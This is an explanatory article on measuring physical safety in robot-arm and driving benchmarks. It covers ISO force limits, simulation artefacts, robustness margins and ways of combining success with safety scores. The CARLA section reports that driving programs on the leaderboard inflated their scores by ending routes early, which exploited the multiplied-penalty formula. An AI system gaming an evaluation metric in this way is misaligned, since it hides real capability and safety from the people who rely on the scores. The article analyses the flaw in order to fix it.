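In sustained (quasi-static) contact, the robot clamps a body part that cannot move away. In brief (transient) contact, the body part can recoil, and the limit is twice as high. The two also produce different force curves. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* describes the force in an impact as rising and falling quickly, whereas the force in pinching builds up slowly and stays constant once the robot has stopped.

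The 200-newton limit that Fan and colleagues use is a stand-in based on ISO/TS 15066. It suits scenes without people, but it is well above the limit for sustained contact with a hand or chest. A robot arm that stays below it could still hurt someone by trapping their fingers against a table.

A flat palm and a screwdriver can push with the same force but exert very different pressures, because pressure is force divided by contact area. A force of 100 newtons gives 10 newtons per square centimetre through a pad of 10 square centimetres, but 200 through an edge of half a square centimetre. The standard therefore sets separate limits for force and pressure, and a robot must meet both.

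The limits mark the onset of pain, not injury, and they protect fewer people from pain than that suggests. According to *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, researchers and ISO/TS 15066 treat the third quartile of measured pain thresholds as a suitable value for limits, which is the level at which three-quarters of the people tested have already felt pain. In the study's own tests, the third quartile for pain onset was below the ISO limits, so even more of its subjects would have felt pain at the limit. The subjects reached the highest pain they could bear at levels above the limits, and very few of those who reached it had even minor bruises. A force slightly above the limit is therefore good evidence of pain but weak evidence of injury.

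To connect force to speed, ISO/TS 15066 models the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, as *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines* explains. At maximum compression, the spring has absorbed all the energy of the relative motion, which gives:

**Peak force = closing speed × √(k × m), where m = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)**

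Here k is the stiffness of the spring, and m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms hits a chest with an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. The peak force is 447 newtons at 1 metre per second and 224 newtons at 0.5 metres per second. Only the slower impact stays below the 280-newton limit for brief contact.

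### Measuring force on hardware and in simulation

To measure contact force on a real robot, engineers drive the robot into an instrument that imitates a body part. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* describes an instrument with a load cell, which measures force, behind a spring, and a soft cover that stands in for flesh. Engineers match the spring and cover to the body part and add a pressure-sensing foil on top. They fix the instrument where the robot might hit a person, then run the robot along a set path at its normal or worst-case speed.

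These measurements are fairly consistent. Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont (2022) compared three such instruments in *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* and found that the peak forces they measured differed by 5% on average. A more serious weakness is that the tests cover only a few places and speeds. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the engineer has to choose the critical points from experience. The 2025 standard still requires force and pressure measurements in applications that allow contact.

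A simulator can check every contact in thousands of episodes, but its forces are less trustworthy. A physics engine advances in small time steps, and the force it reports depends on how it spreads a collision over those steps. A 1-kilogram object that stops from 1 metre per second loses 1 newton-second of momentum, so the average force is 500 newtons if the engine stops it in 2 milliseconds, but only 100 newtons if it takes 10. The force also depends on the stiffness of the simulated surfaces, which simulator designers often choose to keep the calculation stable, not to match a real cupboard door. In the spring model above, quadrupling the stiffness doubles the peak force.

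Fan and colleagues acknowledge that MuJoCo, the physics engine they use, smooths brief, high peaks in force and that the sizes of the peaks are partly artefacts. This weakens claims about absolute force more than comparisons between policies in the same simulator. If policy A exceeds 200 simulated newtons twice as often as policy B on the same tasks, policy A probably hits things harder, but a load cell on a real arm would not necessarily measure 200 newtons.

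### Robots that can fall

Stopping usually makes a factory arm safer, but a walking robot that loses power may fall over, and the distance and force measures above do not account for this. In the spring example, the arm hits at 1 metre per second with 4 joules of energy. A 60-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.7 metres releases about 400 joules, although anyone it landed on would absorb only part of that.

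ISO has not finished a standard for such machines. It is drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, and consultation had begun. Work started in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group. That would put publication in about mid-2028. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a home.

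In the meantime, engineers can adapt existing formulas. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) does this for a light curtain, a set of beams that detects when someone enters the robot's area. The required distance from the curtain to the hazard is

**S = K × T + C**

where K is 1.6 metres per second for a walking person or 2.0 for a reaching arm, T is the total stopping time and C allows for how far someone can reach in before the curtain detects them. For a humanoid, T depends on the balancing policy and on where the robot is in its stride. The study therefore bases the distance on the longest stopping time measured, and does not describe it as certified. A humanoid can also walk towards the curtain. If it needs 0.8 seconds to stop and approaches at 0.5 metres per second, K × T rises from 1.28 to 1.68 metres.

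Even this distance does not allow for the robot falling forward after it stops. A benchmark for walking robots should at least count falls separately from collisions and record whether a person was close enough to be hit. A fall in an empty room injures no one, but it may be the best available evidence of what would happen in a crowded room.

### Turning rules into margins

Distances, forces and speeds all produce the same kind of question: did the robot stay on the right side of a limit, and by how much? Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for answering it. An evaluator writes a rule about quantities that change over time, and software computes the rule's robustness, a number that is positive if the episode obeyed the rule and negative if it broke it. For the rule "force always stays below 200 newtons", the robustness is

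**ρ = minimum over time of (200 N − force)**

A peak of 150 newtons gives +50, a peak of 201 gives −1 and a peak of 500 gives −300.

A few additions extend robustness to more complicated rules. If a condition must always hold, robustness is its minimum margin over time, and if it must hold at some point, robustness is the maximum. If an episode must obey two rules, its robustness is the smaller of their margins, or the larger if obeying one is enough. For example, the rule "when a person is within 1 metre, move slower than 0.25 metres per second" means that at every moment the person is at least 1 metre away or the robot is slow. The software can therefore take the larger of the two margins at each moment, then the minimum of those values over the episode.

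Combining rules is difficult when their margins are in different units. Suppose that in one episode a robot arm stays 20 newtons below a 200-newton force limit and nudges a nearby object by 3 millimetres when the limit is 5. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.10 for force and 0.40 for displacement, so the arm came proportionally closer to the force limit, even though the raw displacement margin of 2 millimetres is the smaller number. Fan and colleagues scale their plotted margins this way. Scaling makes the numbers comparable, but it doesn't account for differences in harm, since exceeding a force limit by 10% may be much worse than exceeding a displacement limit by 10%.

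Margins are also useful when readers disagree about the limit. In the simulated kitchen tasks of Fan and colleagues, an average of 49.1% of episodes were safe under the 200-newton limit, compared with 26.3% under a limit of 100 newtons and 76.8% under 500. If evaluators publish the peak force recorded in each episode, and not only whether the episode was safe, readers can recalculate the safety rate for the limit they prefer.

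### Peak, duration and accumulated excess

Robustness describes only the worst moment of an episode. Each example below breaks the 200-newton rule, and the force stays constant while it is above the limit. Accumulated excess is the amount above the limit multiplied by the time spent above it.

| Episode | Peak force | Robustness | Time above limit | Accumulated excess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: sharp knock | 500 N | −300 N | 0.05 s | 15 N·s |
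| B: long push | 230 N | −30 N | 2 s | 60 N·s |
| C: firm bump | 260 N | −60 N | 0.25 s | 15 N·s |

Episode A is the worst by peak, and B by duration and accumulated excess. A and C have the same accumulated excess, although the knock in A might crack a glass that would survive the bump in C. If the arm had pressed on someone's chest, A would exceed the ISO limit for brief contact and B the limit for sustained contact. C would be acceptable if the person could recoil but not if they were pinned against a wall, so the evaluator would also need to know whether the person could move away.

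Fan and colleagues measured how long safety violations lasted in 22,500 simulated episodes. In a typical episode with excessive force, the longest violation lasted 0.05 seconds on tabletop tasks and 0.2 seconds in kitchens. Counting only forces that stayed above the limit for at least 0.1 seconds removed 64% of the tabletop force violations and 30% of the kitchen ones. Some of the short violations may be artefacts of the physics engine, but a real knock can be just as short, so this filter could also remove the impacts that matter most. It makes sense to publish results with and without the filter.

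Duration can mislead in the opposite direction when damage is lasting. Once an arm had pushed a nearby object more than 5 millimetres, the object typically stayed out of place for over two seconds, but that figure depends largely on how soon the episode ended afterwards. An arm that breaks a vase at the start of a 30-second episode would show a violation of nearly 30 seconds, while an arm that does the same damage at the end would show almost none.

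## What do robot-arm benchmarks find when they score both?

In simulated tabletop tasks, robot-arm policies that succeed more than 90% of the time break a safety limit in roughly one episode in five. In simulated kitchens, policies break one in nearly half of their successful episodes. Researchers agree that many violations don't show up in success rates, but they disagree about whether more capable policies are safer.

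### Scoring safety on existing tasks

For SafeVLA-Bench, Fan and colleagues ran 24 policies on two existing simulated benchmarks, then scored the recordings for safety. They left the tasks and success tests unchanged, so the success rates remain comparable with published ones. Eighteen policies attempted LIBERO's tabletop tasks, with 200 episodes in each of four task groups, called suites. Nine policies, three of which also ran on LIBERO, attempted 18 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa-365, with 50 episodes per task.

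An episode is safe if it obeys every rule that applies to its task. There are eight rules:

| What the rule monitors | Limit |
|---|---:|
| Force of the arm or gripper on furniture | 200 N |
| Force of the held object on furniture | 200 N |
| Peak force in any monitored contact | 200 N |
| Movement of an object that is not part of the task | 5 mm |
| Tilt of the held object while the arm carries it | 15° |
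| Downward slip of the held object | 2 cm |
| Torque in the arm's joints | 87 N·m |
| Contact between parts of the arm | none allowed |

Most violations involved force, displaced objects or tilt, and no episode exceeded the limits on torque or slip. Some rules applied to few episodes. The tilt rule covered only 1,800 of the 14,400 LIBERO episodes, so in the rest a policy could hold an object at any angle without penalty.

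To distinguish a contact of 201 newtons from one of 500, Fan and colleagues introduce a Violation Severity Index. It measures how deep each violation goes on a scale from 0 to 1:

**Depth = min(1, amount above the limit / (severe value − limit))**

The severe value is twice the limit, or 400 newtons for force. A contact of 201 newtons has a depth of 0.005, while one of 500 newtons reaches the maximum of 1. An episode's score is the depth of its worst violation, and the index is the average over all episodes, with safe ones counting as 0.

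The index is capped at 1, so it does not distinguish among the worst impacts. Forces of 400 and 4,000 newtons both score 1. Pushing a neighbouring object by 10 millimetres also scores 1, as does any contact between parts of the arm. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that equal depths do not mean equal harm.

### High success, many violations

Fifteen of the 18 LIBERO policies succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, but each broke a rule in 18–28% of episodes. The safest, VLA-Adapter, succeeded in 97.6% of episodes and was safe in 82.0%. In the kitchens, 38.0% to 55.8% of successes were unsafe, depending on the policy.

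Policies rank differently on safety than on success. On LIBERO, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 94.2% of episodes and OpenVLA-7B in 69.4%, but OpenVLA-7B was safe more often (77.4% compared with 72.0%). In the kitchens, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranked first for success and sixth of nine for safety. The safety ranking can also depend on whether frequency or severity is measured. π0 had the fewest unsafe successes in the kitchens (12.3% of episodes) but the worst severity index (0.318). It had few unsafe successes partly because it succeeded in only 32.4% of episodes.

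The rankings depend somewhat on the limits. Fan and colleagues rescored the same episodes under six moderate changes to the limits, ranging from half to 2.5 times the originals. For each of the five suites (four from LIBERO, plus the kitchens) and three safety measures, they checked whether the top policy stayed the same. It did in 72 of 90 cases. This overstates the stability, because in 33 of the 90 the new limit did not change any policy's score. In the other 57, the top policy stayed the same 39 times. The force limit matters most. When it was set to 500 newtons, the safest policy lost or shared first place in all five suites.

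In some tasks, every policy that succeeds does so unsafely at least some of the time. Fan and colleagues looked at 58 tasks in which at least three policies succeeded, and for each they found the policy with the smallest share of unsafe successes. Even this policy had some unsafe successes in 26 of the tasks, and in four of those, more than half of its successes were unsafe. When the task was to move an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode of every policy broke a rule. Perhaps no arm can do this task within the limits, or perhaps none of these policies has learned how. If a human operator did it within the limits by remote control, that would show that an arm can.

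The safety labels can also help train a policy. Fan and colleagues collected 1,600 episodes from π0.5 on one LIBERO suite and formed 607 pairs, each with a safe success and an unsafe success from the same starting position. They applied direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to favour the better of two examples. Averaged over three training runs, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Success labels alone could not have produced this gain, because both episodes in each pair succeeded.

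The test used new starting positions, but the same suite and the same rules used to select the training examples, so it does not show whether the arm became gentler in ways those rules don't measure. The choice of starting positions probably matters too, since π0.5 was safe in only 75.5% of episodes on this suite in the main benchmark.

### Risk short of a violation

Lyu and colleagues took the opposite approach in ForesightSafety-VLA and built hazards into the tasks. They adapted RoboTwin tasks into 66 scenarios with hot cookware, fragile neighbouring objects, forbidden zones near table edges and steps that the robot must do in order. Using the warning zones described earlier, the software records risk before the robot breaks a rule and adds it up as a cumulative cost:

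**Cumulative cost = Σ (weight of hazard × cost of the current margin), over all time steps and hazards**

The cost is zero outside the warning zone and grows as the robot moves deeper into it. In the earlier example of a hot surface, with a 5-centimetre limit and a warning zone out to 10 centimetres, suppose the cost per step is the number of centimetres the arm is inside the zone. An arm that spends seven steps at 7 centimetres (7 × 3) and an arm that spends three steps at 3 centimetres (3 × 7) both have a total cost of 21, but only the second has committed a violation, because it went past the 5-centimetre limit.

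A companion measure, risk exposure time, counts the steps an arm spends in a warning or violation zone. It is seven for the first arm and three for the second. Lyu and colleagues illustrate it with an episode in which a robot successfully lifts a pot. The robot spent about 60% of the episode in the warning or violation zone for a forbidden boundary, and about 40% in the one for a heat source. It crossed the boundary only briefly and never broke the heat rule, so a violation count would miss most of the time it spent at risk.

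Lyu and colleagues also offer a single score, safety-adjusted success. Each safe success earns

**exp(−λ × cumulative cost / episode length)**

and every other episode earns zero. The score is the average over all episodes. With λ set to 1, as in their tests, a safe success with an average cost of 0.2 per step earns 0.82. The adjustment lowers the policy OpenVLA-oft from 42% safe success to a score of 35%, and ACT from 20% to 12%. The size of the reduction depends on λ, which is a choice and not a measurement. The cumulative cost itself seems more useful. When the researchers degraded the camera images, it rose noticeably before safe success collapsed.

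### Are more capable policies safer?

Lyu and colleagues found that the more successful policies were also safer. The table gives their results for four policies, with the last three columns calculated from the published shares of the four outcomes.

| Policy | Success | Episodes with a violation | Unsafe share of successes | Unsafe share of failures | Violating episodes per 100 successes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
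| OpenVLA-oft | 48% | 21% | 12.5% | 28.8% | 44 |
| RDT | 40% | 36% | 25.0% | 43.3% | 90 |
| DP | 34% | 42% | 29.4% | 48.5% | 124 |
| ACT | 32% | 49% | 37.5% | 54.4% | 153 |

Fan and colleagues ran five policies on the same kitchen tasks and starting conditions. Success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe episodes stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%.

| Policy | Success | Episodes with a violation | Unsafe share of successes | Unsafe share of failures | Violating episodes per 100 successes |
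|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 48.0% | 46% | 49% | 111 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 53.6% | 49.0% | 46% | 53% | 91 |
| PRTS | 64.1% | 48.8% | 47% | 51% | 76 |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 51.1% | 46% | 63% | 75 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 49.9% | 46% | 67% | 61 |

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because in both tables stronger policies commit fewer violations per completed task. But in the kitchens this is only because they complete more tasks. Their attempts are as likely to include a violation as those of weaker policies.

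Counting failed episodes does not explain the difference, because both groups count them and the two patterns remain among successful episodes alone. Inactivity doesn't explain it either. Fan and colleagues found that leaving out episodes without contact would change a policy's safe share by at most 3.8 percentage points.

Inactivity did distort results in another benchmark. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, tested policies on 200 household tasks. Before any training on these tasks, three policies were safe in 78–83% of episodes but succeeded in less than 2%. Between half and four-fifths of this apparent safety came from episodes in which the arm never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore split the violation rate into two factors:

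**Violation rate = share of episodes with contact × violation rate among those episodes**

Training raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 acted from 41% to 84% and cut its violation rate when it acted from 54% to 21%. Its overall violation rate fell only from 22% to 18%. SmolVLA's overall rate rose from 17% to 37%, even though its violation rate when it acted fell. A policy can become safer when it acts and still cause more violations because it acts more often. Success alone was also a poor guide to safety here. After training, π0 and π0.5 both succeeded in about 32% of episodes, but π0 committed violations in 24% and π0.5 in 18%.

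Task difficulty explains part of the pattern in Fan and colleagues' wider data, but not Lyu and colleagues' ranking. When Fan and colleagues pooled the suites, success and safety rose together, with a Kendall correlation of 0.53 on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). But 78% of the pairs compared results from different suites, and the kitchens have both low success and low safety. Within a suite, the correlation was 0.34, so the more successful of two policies was also the safer one about two-thirds of the time. The four policies in the first table all faced the same scenarios, so differences in difficulty cannot have produced their order.

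The choice of policies may contribute. Lyu and colleagues' table includes ACT and DP, which lack the large pretrained vision-language models behind most of the kitchen policies, so their errors may be cruder. With only four policies, the success and safety rankings would also match by chance one time in 24, although the researchers report a similar pattern in other models.

The most convincing explanation is that the benchmarks test different kinds of hazard. Many of Lyu and colleagues' scenarios penalise imprecision, so a policy that perceives and moves accurately can finish the task and avoid a hot pan. *RoboPRO* (2026), a benchmark with obstacles, fits this explanation. Of three policies, π0.5 had the highest success rate in clutter and the lowest overall collision rate. In Fan and colleagues' kitchens, the most common violation was excessive force, which occurred in 34–52% of episodes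 depending on the policy. They point out that policies typically learn to reproduce demonstrated actions, and that the success tests ignore force. A better policy can therefore open more cupboards while hitting them just as hard. They present this explanation as consistent with their results but did not test it.

A comparison by Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) in *SAFEMANIP* supports the idea that the setting matters. They wrote ten rules about the order of events. For instance, a gripper that has touched raw food must be sanitised before it touches a clean bowl, and an object must settle after the robot lets go. They divide the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied, to avoid penalising policies that get further through a task.

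On LIBERO's tabletop tasks, more successful policies had fewer violations per opportunity, with a correlation of −0.99. On RoboCasa365's kitchen tasks, the correlation was +0.66, but with only five policies, chance alone would produce one that strong more than one time in five. This suggests that the safety advantage of more successful policies on tabletops does not carry over to kitchens, but it is too little evidence for Huang and colleagues to describe the most capable kitchen policies as the most prone to violations.

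On average, Fan and colleagues found that about 56% of failures and 19% of successes on LIBERO were unsafe, so a policy that turns failures into successes should have far fewer violations. In the kitchens, the shares were about 57% and 46%, so the same improvement removes few violations. Huang and colleagues also found that failures had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successes.

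#### When the scoring is wrong

Faulty software can create a false relationship between capability and safety. VLA-Arena is a benchmark of 170 tasks in 11 suites with three levels of difficulty, according to *LoopVLA* (2026). Five of the suites test safety. The leaderboard reports success and a safety cost, which increases by 10 points for each detected event, such as a fallen object or a time step in which the gripper touches an obstacle.

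Jiang (2026), in *Rewarding Success as Risk*, tested the scoring software with a robot that never moved. One version counted 87% of teapots as fallen, along with every object in the static-obstacle tests. The software compared each object with a stored position or orientation that did not match the object's starting one. It also penalized falls only when the robot completed its task, so successful policies were penalized for falls that had not happened.

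Jiang then scored identical recordings of two policies with the old and new versions of the software:

| Policy | Success | Cost, old version | Cost, new version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| π0 | 89.4% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| SmolVLA | 36.0% | 3.9 | 15.3 |

The old version made the more capable policy look more dangerous, while the new version makes it look safer. Of the 30 leaderboard entries, 26 have a numerical pattern consistent with the old version, although this doesn't prove that the old version produced them. The new version may also be wrong. Nearly all of SmolVLA's extra penalty comes from failed episodes, in which the penalty for gripper contact grows with every step. Every benchmark could easily check its scoring software by running a motionless robot through it.

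The evidence so far does not support a general rule that more capable arm policies are safer. More capable policies tend to avoid harm caused by clumsiness, and they usually commit fewer violations per successful task. But there is little reason to expect them to avoid harm that neither their training nor the success test discourages.

### People, aftermath and long tasks

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 75 tasks, including some with simulated human hands, which may be moving. Any safety violation ends the episode as a failure, so the success rate counts only safe successes. This rule is simple and strict, but it doesn't show how often the arm would have finished the task after a violation, or what further damage it would have done.

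In the hardest hand-avoidance tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of episodes and collided in 10.0%. Many of the other failures were harmless, with the arm hesitating until time ran out, getting stuck in an awkward position or picking up the wrong object. Cui and colleagues report that training on 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50 reduced collisions from 12.7% to 10.0%. Each test had 150 episodes, so collisions fell from 19 to 15, which is weak evidence that more data made the policy safer.

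They also tested whether models recognise dangerous instructions, giving each model a still image and a command. One model, RoboBrain2.0, refused 80% of openly malicious requests but only 20% of those with a subtle hazard. No robot moves in this test, so it measures judgement, not physical behaviour.

Luo and colleagues look at what happens before and after the main movement. In SafeStage, 27 of the 97 tasks begin with a hazard that the robot must resolve first, such as the bottle leaning on the coffee can described earlier. Another 40 concern the movement itself, and 30 concern the state in which the robot leaves things. After each success, the software holds the arm still for five seconds and checks whether any objects roll, slide or fall. For example, an orange dropped onto a plate may count as delivered and then bounce off.

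The models did worst on hazards present at the start, with violations in 92% of episodes, compared with 68% for hazards during movement and 52% for hazards in the final state. Overall, 71% of successful episodes were unsafe. That share varied little with capability. It was 71% for Cosmos3, which had the highest success rate (52% of episodes), and 79% for GR00T N1.7, which had the lowest (11%). GR00T had the lowest violation rate for final states, possibly because it reached that stage less often.

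Telling the policies to be careful did not help much. A general reminder to act safely raised safe success from 9.8% to 10.1%, but describing the specific hazard lowered it to 5.9% and reduced total success from 33.7% to 22.0%. These policies apparently could not turn a longer instruction into safer actions.

In Huang and colleagues' kitchens, violations per opportunity rose from about 0.03 in the simplest tasks to about 0.075 in long ones. Some of the highest rates were in episodes where the robot completed its task. When robots plated and served food, successful episodes had about 0.10 violations per opportunity, compared with 0.06 for all episodes.

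All these benchmarks depend on rules written in advance. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) instead reports what experts saw when they watched policies attempt household activities from the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark. The experts sorted failures into ten categories, including collisions, poor handling of objects and confusion between two tasks. Watching can reveal problems that no rule covers, but it is slow. A list of reasons for failure also does not measure how dangerous the successful episodes were.

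### Checks against human judgement and real robots

Human labels support some of the automatic scoring. Luo and colleagues asked reviewers to judge 240 simulated episodes from video without seeing the software's results. The reviewers agreed with 96% of the violations the software reported, and the software detected 99% of the violations the reviewers saw. This agreement is strong evidence that the software detects visible events such as falls, but the reviewers could tell little about force from video.

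The limitation may help explain a large gap between two sets of results for RoboCasa-365. In *SafeCasa* (2026), people labelled 520 episodes from robot policies and judged 41 of the 399 successes (10%) unsafe. The automatic rules of Fan and colleagues gave 38–56%. The tasks and policies may differ, and a gripper pressing on a cupboard with 250 newtons could also look normal on video. Failures were more dangerous than successes in the human labels too, with 42 of 121 (35%) judged unsafe.

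Evidence from physical arms is scarce. Lyu, Huang, Cui, Luo and their colleagues worked only in simulation. Fan and colleagues ran a small trial on a physical arm, which covered two of their eight rules and which people scored from video. Of the 26 successes, 4 were unsafe, but with so few successes the true share of unsafe ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 34%.

Peng and colleagues made the most direct comparison, running three trained policies on a physical Franka arm and in similar simulated scenes, with 30 episodes for each of twelve combinations of policy, task and conditions. Simulated and real success rates correlated closely (0.91), as did rates of safe success (0.88), and the three policies ranked in the same order for safe success every time. Simulated and real violation rates had almost no correlation (0.09).

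Scoring may explain some of this, because a human operator judged the physical episodes while software judged the simulated ones. The physical scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately. The same kinds of accident did appear in both. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm. Simulation correctly showed that the policy could do this, but it did not reliably predict how often violations would happen on the real arm.

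## How can capability and safety be combined in one result?

Two policies are easy to rank when one completes more tasks and causes less harm. If the one that completes more tasks also causes more harm, the ranking depends on how the benchmark combines the two measures. Any rule that combines them into a single number determines how much extra task completion makes up for a violation.

Suppose two driverless cars each attempt 100 routes. Car A finishes every route but causes a collision with another vehicle on 10 of them. Car B never hits anything and finishes 90 routes, but stops harmlessly halfway along the other 10. The table compares the cars under five rules, assuming that neither incurs any other penalty.

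| Rule | Car A | Car B | Better car |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Multiplied penalty (CARLA 2.1 driving score) | 95.9 | 95.0 | A |
| Gates and weights (nuPlan score) | 90.0 | 98.4 | B |
| Share of safe successes | 90% | 90% | tie |
| Most routes finished, with at most 5 collisions allowed | over the limit | 90 | B |
| Pareto frontier | on it | on it | undecided |

### Multiplied penalties

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard that ranks driving programs on fixed routes. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction penalty between 0 and 1. In version 2.0 of the leaderboard, every infraction multiplied the penalty by a fixed factor. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* lists factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.70 for running a red light, so a car that did both and finished its route scored 100 × 0.50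 × 0.70, or 35.

The trouble is that the penalty keeps shrinking as the car drives on. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when a car would do better to stop. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the fraction completed, and I the factor by which infractions reduce the score in an average kilometre. Then

**Expected driving score = 100 × x × I^(xL)**

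Completion grows in proportion to distance, while the penalty decays exponentially, so on a long route the penalty eventually wins. The score peaks where its derivative is zero, which happens when 1 + xL ln I = 0. The best stopping point is therefore

**x = −1 / (L × ln I)**

Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated L = 10.295 and I = 0.43 for their own driving model. This gives x = 0.115, so the car should stop after about 1.2 kilometres and leave almost nine-tenths of the route undriven. The best stopping distance is −1 / ln I kilometres, regardless of the route's length.

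They then made the model stop after 1.5 kilometres and compared the results on 20 long routes:

| | Drives on | Stops after 1.5 km |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average route completion | 68.5% | 11.5% |
| Average infraction penalty | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Driving score | 0.96 | 5.10 |

The score rose fivefold although the model's driving had not improved. (The first two rows do not multiply to give the third, because the leaderboard multiplies them for each route and then averages the products.)

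The formula slightly exaggerates the flaw because it applies the penalty to the average number of infractions, instead of averaging the penalty over drives with different numbers of infractions. If every infraction were a collision with a vehicle, occurring at random at a steady rate, the best distance would be 1.5 kilometres instead of 1.2, and the expected score there would be 5.4, close to what the researchers measured.

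Stopping early raises the score whenever x is below 1, which happens when I is less than e^(−1/L). The threshold for these routes is 0.907, so any car that loses more than about 9% of its score per kilometre would score higher by stopping early. The flaw hardly matters on short routes. Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark, uses 220 routes of about 150 metres each, which puts the threshold at roughly 0.001.

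Zimmerlin and colleagues noticed that no good entry on the leaderboard had completed more than 18.1% of its routes, and inferred that all of them stopped early, whether deliberately or not. Low completion alone is weak evidence of this, since cars also get stuck. But the CARLA team later confirmed that participants had learned to raise their scores by ending the simulation partway.

### CARLA's revised formula

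In March 2025 the leaderboard moved to version 2.1. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the new penalty as

**Infraction penalty = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ cⱼ × nⱼ)**

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is a coefficient for that type. The table shows how much of its score a car keeps after a single infraction.

| Infraction | Share kept in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Share kept in 2.1 |
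|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| Hitting another vehicle | 60% | 0.70 | 59% |
| Hitting a static object | 65% | 0.60 | 63% |
| Running a red light | 70% | 0.40 | 71% |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 70% | 0.40 | 71% |
| Running a stop sign | 80% | 0.25 | 80% |

The two versions give almost the same score for one infraction but different scores for many. A car that finishes its route after ten collisions with vehicles scores 0.6 under version 2.0 and 12.5 under version 2.1.

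This slower decline removes the general incentive to stop. If a car adds K to the sum in every kilometre, its score after a fraction x of the route is

**Driving score = 100 × x / (1 + K × L × x)**

This score always increases with x. On a 10-kilometre route with K = 1, the car has 5.0 points after a tenth of the route, 8.3 after half and 9.1 at the end, so the second half adds less than one point. Only the sum in the denominator is linear, although CARLA describes the new penalty itself as linear.

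The argument assumes a steady rate of infractions. If the end of a route is unusually dangerous, stopping can still raise the expected score. Suppose a car has driven nine-tenths of its route without an infraction, and the last stretch carries some risk of hitting another vehicle. Stopping gives 90 points. Driving on gives 100 points without a collision and 59 with one, so a program built only to maximize its expected score should stop if the chance of a collision exceeds about 24%. This incentive may be good, since a cautious human might stop too.

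The coefficients also set exchange rates. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes scores 50, the same as a car that harms nobody and stops halfway. One pedestrian adds as much to the sum as four stop signs. The impact speed makes no difference. (A later section considers how to justify such weights.)

In version 2.1, each further collision lowers the score by less than the one before. Finished routes with zero to four pedestrian collisions score 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20, so the first collision removes 50 points and the fourth removes 5. The deductions also shrank in version 2.0, but there each collision halved the remaining score, while in version 2.1 the first removes a half of it, the second a third and the third a quarter. A program that already crashes often therefore gains few points by avoiding one more crash.

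Under the new formula, a car with fewer collisions does not always score higher. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) added a collision predictor to an existing driving model in two ways. One version had 1.58 collisions per kilometre and completed 46.4% of its routes. The other had 1.61 and completed 41.9%, but scored slightly higher, 5.07 against 4.88. The researchers suggest that the first version broke more traffic rules. Each version was run only three times, so the difference may also be due to chance.

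Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, which multiplies route completion by the penalty per kilometre, I, instead of the penalty accumulated over the whole drive. The score then rises linearly with distance. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) adopted this version for long routes because the original score can fall as completion rises. But its scores depend on the unit of distance. A car that finishes its route with I = 0.5 per kilometre scores 50, and a car that completes 60% with I = 0.8 scores 48. If I is measured per mile, the same cars score 33 and 42, so their order reverses.

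### Gates and weighted averages

CARLA's formula lets a car keep part of its score after any collision. A stricter method, called a gate, multiplies the whole score by zero when the car breaks an essential rule, so nothing else the car does can make up for the violation.

nuPlan is a benchmark for planners, the part of a driving program that chooses the car's path and speed. It starts each simulation from a situation in 1,282 hours of recorded human driving in four cities. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, define its score for each scenario as

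**Scenario score = product of the gates × weighted average of the other measures**

The gates set the score to zero for an at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, or for leaving the drivable area. Hitting a single object such as a traffic cone halves the score. Driving between 2 and 6 metres into oncoming traffic also halves it, and going further gives zero. A car that makes too little progress also gets zero, and *Driving is a Game* (2025) puts that threshold at 20% of the human driver's progress. The other measures are time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), speed-limit compliance (4) and comfort (2).

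Suppose a car covers 80% of the distance that the human driver did, keeps a safe time to collision, obeys the speed limit and brakes uncomfortably hard. Its weighted average is (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.8 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 16, or 0.81. If it also clips a cone, its score falls to 0.41, and if it hits a cyclist, its score falls to 0.

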